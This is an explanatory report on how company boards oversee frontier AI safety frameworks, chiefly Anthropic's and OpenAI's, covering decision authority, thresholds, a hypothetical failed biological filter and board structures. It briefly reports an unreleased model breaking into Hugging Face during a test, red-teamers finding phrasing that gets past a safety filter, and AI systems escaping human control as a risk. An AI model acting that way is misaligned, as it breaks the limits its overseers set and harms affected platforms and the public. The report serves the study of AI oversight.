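# How boards oversee AI safety frameworks and weigh safety measures against commercial costs

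## What AI safety frameworks are and why they reach the board

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and operate software, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did a single job. Companies that build frontier models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Training a model on a very large amount of data produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and can usually retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review to which more than 100 experts contributed.

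A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These documents cover rare and very large harms rather than everyday faults such as wrong answers: help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself or escape human control. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) described harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California and New York have since set much lower thresholds in their laws, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars in damage, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

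A safety framework is mostly engineering, but following one may require a company to hold back a finished product. The framework then becomes a matter for the board of directors, which is responsible for the company as a whole.

### From a test to a decision

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise, called an if-then commitment. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections working before it goes further.

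The process begins with testing the model. Testers may give it exam questions in virology, set it long practical tasks, or have specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from it, which is called red-teaming. Some run trials that compare a group of people working with the model to a similar group working without it. Testers want to measure the model's full ability, so they first have to get past any refusals it has learned, which can make it look weaker than it is. The timing of tests also matters because a model grows more capable as it trains. Anthropic's first policy called for a test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) and another every three months to catch gains from new tools. Anthropic also intended its tests to give early warning, with a sixfold margin, so that training could safely continue while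 the testers worked.

The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must apply stronger protections. Companies word these thresholds differently. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At the time, Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons was significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's also concerned help to novices, but measured it against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's depended on whether the model's help would add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues found the same difference in the thresholds for cyberattacks, and they point out that a single model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's.

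A model over the threshold needs safeguards, meaning protections against misuse, theft or misbehaviour. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal that gave the approach its general form, gives the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory work. The developer would have to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, whether by restricting use, monitoring it or training the model to refuse very reliably. The developer would also need security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the weights. If it could not prevent misuse, it would have to avoid deploying the model at all, even to its own staff (internal deployment). If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models of this kind until its security was good enough.

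Safeguards need to be tested separately from capabilities. A capability test measures what a model could do with every protection removed, while a safeguard test keeps the protections on and has attackers try to get harmful help. Anthropic's first policy called for world-class experts to try and fail to get such help from its more dangerous class of models before any release. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject.

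Finally, the company decides whether to release the model to everyone, offer it to a few vetted customers, keep it for internal use, or stop work on it. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for withholding a release and eight had conditions for halting development.

### How the frameworks spread

The general idea and the first example arrived almost together. METR, which then went by the name ARC Evals, had been advising several companies on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic's took effect on 19 September 2023, with thanks to ARC Evals for its advice, and METR published its own account a week later. A good policy, METR wrote, should cover:

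- the observations that would show it was unsafe to go on building more capable models
- the protections that the company needs in order to contain the danger
- the tests that would catch early warning signs
- the company's readiness to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly
- a way for others to verify that the company is keeping its word

METR added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It clarified that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that the original wording would suggest the opposite.

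By the following spring, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had broadly similar frameworks. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK Government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the same commitments. Each would publish a framework, set up accountable governance structures and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not sufficiently mitigate. Four more companies signed later. Twelve had published frameworks by December 2025: the six named at the start, plus Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

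California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of this practice into law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for those rules. Anthropic's first voluntary policy committed it to pause training or delay a release whenever its protections were inadequate for its models' capabilities. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that stopped alone might just let less careful ones take the lead.

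### Boards, committees and managers

A board of directors is a small group, usually elected by the shareholders, that appoints and can remove the chief executive. It also approves the company's largest decisions and most important policies, and oversees the risks that could ruin the company or do great damage to others. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the business from day to day. Boards in every industry find oversight difficult because most of what directors know about the company comes from the managers they oversee. A committee is a group of directors that handles one subject for the board, such as audit or executive pay. Some committees can decide on the board's behalf, while others can only advise it.

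The law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors can give weight to public safety without first showing that it is profitable.

### Why the question reaches directors

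AI safety frameworks need directors' judgment because test results don't always settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold or what to do about it. After two and a half years with its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. In such cases it chose to apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution, as it first did in May 2025.

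Even a perfect measurement of risk would not settle how much risk to accept. In aviation and nuclear power, risk managers work with explicit numerical limits. AI safety frameworks typically have none, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and developers often set their risk tolerance implicitly through their actions. There is also no established way for anyone else to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The company therefore makes the decision itself, although most of the people a bad decision would harm are outside the company.

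Safety frameworks also reach the board because they affect the company's finances. Anthropic promised in its first policy to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training if one proved necessary. A safety team cannot keep such a promise on its own. The promise affects how much the company borrows, how fast it hires and what it tells investors to expect, and boards ordinarily deal with all of these.

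Companies also have a reason not to find that a model has crossed a threshold, because that finding triggers expensive safeguards or a delay. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's own justifications for rewriting its policy in 2026. It is a fair argument for giving part of the decision to people whose standing in the company does not depend on the launch, but how large a part is less clear. Directors may own shares too, they usually know less about the technology than the staff who ran the tests, and they often learn of a problem late. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the chief executive and a designated safety officer ordinarily make the final decision and inform the board afterwards.

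### A failed test two weeks before launch

In a hypothetical case, a company has finished a model, and tests put it over the framework's threshold for biological weapons. The framework requires a filter that blocks dangerous requests, tight security around the weights, and monitoring of users. Two weeks before launch, the security and monitoring pass their tests, but the filter fails. Biologists the company hired to attack it have found a way to phrase dangerous requests that gets a usable answer about one time in twenty.

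The engineers think they can repair the filter in six weeks. They could widen it tomorrow, but it would then block many harmless questions from medical researchers. The sales staff have promised the date to large customers, and a rival is about to release its own model. Several hundred employees have been using the new model for a month.

The decision to launch after a failed test could belong to the head of the product, the chief executive, a safety officer or a committee of the board, and it matters most who holds it when they disagree. If the safety officer wants to wait and the chief executive does not, the officer needs to know whether he or she can stop the launch or only object to it, and whether the directors will hear about the failed test before or after the launch. A framework should settle these questions, but the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's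 comparison of AI companies' safety practices, found that the newer and fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack clear decision authority. The same issue arises earlier, with the month of internal deployment, which somebody allowed, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision.

A six-week delay means lost revenue, and some customers may switch to the rival permanently. The wider filter would keep the launch on schedule but make the product worse for people with good reasons to use it. Filters also take computing power to run, so even the repaired one will add to the cost of every answer. The board has to weigh these losses against a small chance, which nobody can reliably estimate, of a disaster that would mainly harm people with no connection to the company. If the rival is about to release a comparable model with weaker protections, some executives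 will argue that waiting protects no one. METR anticipated this argument in 2023. It accepted that a developer might in some scenarios continue because others were doing so, but only if the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing the risk and plainly told its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was continuing for this reason and that its work was no longer safe.

Suppose, finally, that the company launches on time and announces that it has followed its framework. To check this claim, outsiders can read the framework and probably a summary of the test results. They can't see the one-in-twenty figure, what the safety officer wrote to the chief executive, or whether the directors discussed it, unless the company publishes these things or someone with inside access reports them. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes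 it hard for a third party to verify even whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, and no standardised audits. They also cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies, which found that the companies had kept some much better than others.

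## What the written frameworks ask of boards

What directors could do about the failed filter depends on what their company has written down about who adopts and changes the framework, who judges that a model has crossed a threshold, who approves a release, who must be told about it, and who can halt it. Anthropic and OpenAI cover most of these points in some detail. At both companies, the chief executive normally decides whether to release a model, acting with one colleague at Anthropic and on the advice of an internal group at OpenAI, and directors mostly become involved after that decision.

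### Anthropic: two people decide

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the dangers of the company's models and explains why the company is going ahead with them. Anthropic's specialists write a draft, then collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will build or release based on it.

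Once Anthropic's managers have approved the report, they must promptly send it to the board, along with their decisions and the internal criticism. The same papers go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors. Including the criticism is a good rule because it lets directors see which staff objections the managers discounted, as well as what they concluded.

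The RSO is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The RSO approves development and release decisions, proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources, receives reports of possible breaches, and interprets unclear wording in the policy. This is a lot to give one person, and the RSO could end up checking their own work by interpreting a rule, approving a release under that interpretation, and then receiving the complaint about it.

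Anthropic has dealt with part of this problem. Staff can take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and if the complaint is about the RSO, they can take it to a member of the board. But the policy has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the RSO, or on what happens when the RSO and the chief executive disagree. On a plain reading, both must approve a decision, so either could block it. An RSO whose job depended on the chief executive might find that veto hard to use.

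Timing is another weakness. Risk Reports follow a calendar rather than model releases, and Anthropic does not promise a new report for each model. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those whose main risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. But it is required to send only the full Risk Report to the board and the LTBT. Directors may well hear about a big launch in other ways, but the policy does not prevent a model from going on sale before any director has seen its test results.

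The board's firmest power is over the policy itself. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT, which has no veto. This power matters because the policy's text defines the thresholds. Three of the four amendments Anthropic made between April and July 2026 changed the definition of a threshold. The July amendment, for instance, established that Anthropic's threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools sped up AI research dramatically but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. A board that approves such a change decides in advance which future models will need stronger protections, probably without a particular model in mind.

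No person or body has an express power to halt a release. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers that appropriate, but it did not say who would decide. The RSO can withhold approval. The board can presumably instruct the chief executive, but that power comes from company law, not the safety framework.

### When Anthropic's board must agree

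If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the two officers. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to what would happen anyway, given the models other companies already offer. Anthropic distinguishes it from absolute risk, which is the total chance of severe harm from the model.

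It makes sense to take this decision away from two managers because a company in a close race can nearly always find a rival whose model is about as dangerous as its own, so managers can make the argument whenever a launch is at stake. Directors and trustees are less involved in the launch and may be harder to persuade.

If Anthropic believes that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies even partly on marginal risk, its Risk Report must compare rivals' models and protections with its own, explain how much the comparison counted, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The approval rule has two gaps. First, the board and the LTBT have to give approval only when the marginal-risk argument plays a *major* role, and nobody is assigned to judge when it does. In practice the chief executive and the RSO would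 probably judge first, and they would have to conclude that their own reasoning needed someone else's consent. Second, the approval is tied to a Risk Report, so if Anthropic relied on marginal risk for a launch between two reports, it is unclear what the board would be approving, or when.

Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the LTBT three further powers. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly on training, tests, protections and risk analyses. The trustees can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, in public or in private. Anthropic consults the board on the choice of reviewers, which the trustees must approve.

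Without such a request, Anthropic guarantees an outside review only if the report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can find that the public version leaves out that much.

These powers give the trustees a source of information outside management, but reviewers' comments may arrive after the models are already in use. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the LTBT, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trustees consider a report, and may later require this. The policy does not give the board a matching right to request a review, although the board could probably insist on one.

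### OpenAI: an advisory group, a chief executive and a power to reverse

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, such as terrorism with known biological agents, and OpenAI must have sufficient protections in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, and it needs protections even while OpenAI is developing it.

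OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, judges which level a model has reached and whether the protections are good enough. It then makes a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has final say within the group. OpenAI specifies that the SAG has no ability to "filibuster", so leadership can decide without its participation. The SAG therefore has less formal power than Anthropic's RSO, whose approval is part of the decision.

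OpenAI's board has stronger written powers than Anthropic's. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's policy gives its board no equivalent powers over an ordinary release. But directors can only reverse a decision they know about, and OpenAI promises the SSC only "visibility into processes" and sets no point at which leadership must tell it about a particular model.

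An earlier statement, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), fills part of this gap. In it, OpenAI committed to having its leaders brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee and the full board would have authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The briefing would have to come before launch for a delay to be possible, but OpenAI did not state this or define a major release.

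In the same statement, OpenAI said it planned a new integrated safety framework that the SSC would approve. The 2025 framework does not require the SSC to approve amendments. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, as it does for a release. A chief executive could therefore redefine a threshold without first asking a director, though the board could reverse the change later.

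On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document with a similar purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to it. Material changes go "for oversight" to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's most advanced models in the EU, but neither has to approve them. For decisions about deployment, the document refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework*. Oddly, directors are sure to see material changes to the legal framework but have no stated part in changing the *Preparedness Framework*, which governs releases.

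OpenAI also sets itself fewer procedural requirements than Anthropic does for responding to rivals' conduct. It allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It sets several conditions for doing so, including a public acknowledgement, but does not require board approval.

Neither company's framework gives directors a standard to apply when they intervene. However, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

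### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI first used its Critical level in 2026, for a model called Astra. That summer another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

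On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was Critical and that the model's protections were sufficient for release. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built a working attack from them. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development in this situation until it had specified protections that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still planning the update. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI thought the existing document no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI described the protections it thought Astra needed in its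 post of 1 September. It was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September.

The company was fairly open about what it paused and which protections it added, but its posts of 18 August and 1 September do not mention the SAG, the SSC or the board. They don't show whether directors approved the release of the company's first Critical model, questioned it, or only received a briefing.

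### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published in 2025 give the board of directors no part in release decisions. Google DeepMind leaves these decisions to internal governance bodies, and its February 2025 version named several, including an AGI Safety Council. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates decide whether to deploy a model with high-risk abilities, and the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more protections. xAI's August 2025 version proposed a "risk owner" for each main area of danger, such as cyberattacks.

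Directors at these companies still have the ordinary powers of a board, but the written frameworks do not set a point at which management must bring them a safety decision. A director who learned of a failed test after a launch therefore could not show that anyone had broken the framework by not telling the board. Directors are furthest removed from these decisions at Google DeepMind, where the board of the parent company, Alphabet, also oversees a search engine, an advertising business and many other operations.

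Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms are detailed enough to compare question by question. The OpenAI column combines its 2025 framework with its 2024 statement on the SSC.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts and amends the framework? | The chief executive and RSO propose; the board approves after consulting the LTBT | The SAG recommends; the chief executive or a designee decides |
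| Who judges that a threshold is crossed? | Internal specialists assess; the chief executive and RSO rule on the assessment | The SAG, with the final decision left to the chief executive or a designee |
| Who approves a release? | The chief executive and RSO; the board and LTBT must also approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive or a designee |
| Who must hear about it? | The board and LTBT, after each Risk Report; the LTBT also through regular briefings | The SSC, through briefings on major releases |
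| Who can halt it? | Nobody by name; the RSO can withhold approval | The board can reverse a decision; the SSC, along with the board, can delay a release |

### The failed filter under each framework

In the earlier example, a filter against help with biological weapons failed its test two weeks before launch and needed six weeks of repair.

If the company worked under Anthropic's policy, the result would go first to the specialists who assess risk. For models over its threshold for such weapons, Anthropic plans to keep filters at least as robust as the first ones it introduced for this purpose. The specialists would probably report that this filter fell short of that standard. The chief executive and the RSO would then decide whether to launch. If the chief executive wanted to go ahead and the RSO refused to approve the launch, the policy has no next step, such as referring the dispute to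 the board, even though directors would be most useful at this point.

Suppose instead that both officers wanted to launch. Anthropic has committed to keep its protections as described in its latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next Risk Report. It must try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but it treats temporary changes separately. The officers might argue that six weeks with a weak filter was temporary. The board could then learn of the change months later, unless an employee reported a possible breach. If an investigation confirmed the breach and found a material safety risk, Anthropic would have to notify the board promptly.

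If the chief executive's case for launching became that the rival's model would give the same dangerous help anyway, marginal risk would be playing a major role, and the board and the LTBT would have to approve the Risk Report.

Under OpenAI's framework the same result would go through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG reads it and finds that the model has reached the High level for biology. If it had doubts, it could first ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.
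2. Staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways the harm could happen, how well each protection works, how much risk remains and where the evidence is weak. The filter's one-in-twenty failure rate belongs here.
3. The SAG can recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the filter, or find the protections insufficient and suggest others. It aims to disrupt plans as little as it safely can, so it might propose the wider filter or a launch for vetted customers only.
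4. The chief executive or a designee decides. The framework rules out releasing a High model without sufficient protections, but this same person has the final say on whether they are sufficient.
5. The SSC can ask to see both reports, and the board can reverse the decision. If the briefing came before the launch, the directors might have a few days to act. If it came afterwards, they would be withdrawing a product that customers had already started to use.

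OpenAI's procedure is better at producing a document that directors can request. If they knew to ask, they would find the figure in a report about this particular model, whereas at Anthropic they might have to wait for the next Risk Report. Anthropic's procedure, however, places a stronger check on the chief executive by involving a second person.

Neither procedure does much about the month of internal deployment before launch. For biological dangers at the High level, OpenAI requires tight security during development but protections against misuse only before external release. Anthropic must include an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage by the AI itself or of automated research. It does not have to include an unreleased model just because the model is skilled with biological weapons.

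### Whether boards should approve the most dangerous releases

GovAI has suggested that boards sign off on releases above a set capability level. The main argument for this is that directors who can only reverse a decision must find out about it, form a view and then overrule a chief executive whom they chose and usually trust. If their approval is required, the chief executive has to bring them the evidence before launch and can't release the product until they approve it. A capability level is also a better trigger than Anthropic's test of whether marginal risk played a "major role" in the decision, because it depends on what the model can do rather than on how managers describe their reasoning.

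One objection is that directors would be slow and out of their depth. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. In October 2024 the company moved away from having its board approve safety tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever. A board that meets a few times a year and has two days to read a technical file may simply agree with management. Its signature would then do some harm, because executives could cite it in their defense if something went wrong.

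Managers would also keep some control over when the board had to act, because at both companies staff first judge whether a model has crossed the level and the chief executive makes the final decision. A sign-off rule would give managers another reason to find that a model was just below it.

The burden on the board would depend mostly on the level at which the rule applies. OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, so a rule at that level would by now bring most of its major launches to the board. A rule at the Critical level would have applied for the first time to Astra. Directors can reasonably study a decision that rare, and the delay would have been short compared with the weeks OpenAI had already spent strengthening its protections. The rule would have to cover more than public release, because a Critical model needs protections during development, and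 the company would have been training and using it for months before its launch came to the board.

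## Who can appoint directors, remove them and stop a release

Requiring directors to approve a release protects the public only if they can refuse without losing their seats. The power to elect and remove directors therefore matters as much as anything in a safety framework. People without a vote can also influence the board, as employees and investors did at OpenAI in 2023.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

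In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Investors in the subsidiary could not elect or remove the directors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors brought Altman back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

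OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. It lost the dispute because nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

The dispute is weaker evidence about safety decisions than it might seem. The directors reportedly acted partly out of concern for safety, but people still disagree about what happened, and an independent review found a breakdown in trust. Employees might also have accepted a six-week delay to one model, since that would have been a much smaller sacrifice than losing a chief executive most of them supported.

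In a paper that Gioino reports, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter argue that people appointed to protect a company's mission can hurt both its investors and the mission. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli seller. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever, and the company lost more than $20 billion in market value within months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the seller permanent rights, the outcome they had tried to prevent.

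Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe company, yet he is still in charge, and the directors and leading researchers who worried most about safety have left. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the board had done nothing. But the directors in both cases used a drastic power and lost most of their influence. OpenAI's directors now also have the power to delay a single product, which might be easier to use.

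### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain reviewed term by term in September 2026. These are the most important for safety decisions:

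- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must set aside shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC, a committee of the nonprofit's board, oversees how the PBC develops and releases models. It can require protections, and it can halt a release.
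- The SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the PBC's board meetings.
- The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or to create new stock that can vote for directors.

The rule about the mission is stricter than the ordinary rule for a PBC, whose directors balance several interests. An OpenAI director considering the failed biological filter would have to ignore the revenue lost in a six-week delay. A determined director could probably still take that revenue into account by arguing that OpenAI needs it to achieve its mission, but would have to make the argument openly, where colleagues could challenge it.

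The SSC's power to halt a release is also clearer here than in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so an employee who read only that document would not learn that the committee can halt a release.

Outsiders cannot tell how far the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) right of approval extends, because OpenAI has not published the contract that grants it or explained what counts as a safety and security matter. A decision to release a model that could help build weapons surely counts, but it is less clear whether a military contract does. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

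The two attorneys general are the main outside check on these powers. OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly, and the nonprofit must give them 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a reduction in its own rights. Nothing about the meetings is public. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if the company asked to change these terms because investors disliked the structure.

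### What OpenAI's safety committee has done

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay." He said that in many other cases the committee had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. The committee had met no pushback, he said.

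This is valuable evidence because it is sworn testimony that directors slowed down a release. It also suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before launch, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not require.

OpenAI has not disclosed when the two requests came, what prompted them or how they affected the models. A three-day delay to finish paperwork would mean much less than a two-month delay over a failed safeguard. The SSC is older than the restructuring, so both requests may predate its current powers. Kolter spoke of requests, and it is unclear whether management could have refused. Managers might not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has only asked for delays that caused them little trouble.

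When OpenAI made the SSC independent of management in September 2024, Kolter served on it with Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, who had kept his board seat through the 2023 dispute; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and by September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

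A part-time committee without its own staff will struggle to check what managers tell it. It can refuse to approve a model until it gets better data, as Kolter described, but someone first has to notice that the data are poor. Even a few full-time analysts reporting to the SSC would probably strengthen it more than another formal power.

The two boards also overlap. When Not For Private Gain carried out its review, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. If the nonprofit's directors had used their power to remove the PBC's board, they would mostly have been removing themselves. A majority could still remove one colleague, including Altman, but the nonprofit was unlikely to act against a PBC board made up of the same people. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

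Overlap does have an advantage, because directors who attend the PBC's meetings hear about its business firsthand, while a wholly separate nonprofit board might hear very little. The attorneys general settled for a compromise that required at least one director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026.

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's LTBT. If he stays off the PBC's board, his appointment meets the requirement. The nonprofit also now has two directors, Christiano and Kolter, who can judge technical evidence about a model for themselves. Directors who serve on both boards would still far outnumber these two.

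### How Anthropic's trust gained its majority

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in its current form in 2023. Under ordinary company law, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have good reason to put shareholders first. Anthropic argued that this arrangement works badly when a company's mistakes could harm people who have no dealings with it. It therefore created a special class of stock, Class T, for the LTBT. The trustees must use this stock to make sure that Anthropic balances its shareholders' interests with its public purpose.

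The trustees would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board later grew to seven seats. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The business ethicist Kingston noted that Anthropic then announced that the trust had chosen a majority of the directors.

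The trust's majority lasted about a month. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out from public documents that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust had the right to a majority but could not outvote him while it left the seat empty.

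### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before such a sale, an American company must file a disclosure document called an S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, divides ownership into five classes of stock. Some classes carry votes but no right to the company's profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
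|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT, with one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors, now four of seven | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, with one share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | No |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
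| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The two percentages in the table apply only to the general vote. The trust has a separate right to elect four directors, so the founders cannot use their 50.1% to fill those seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) confirms from the final prospectus that the general vote elects only three directors.

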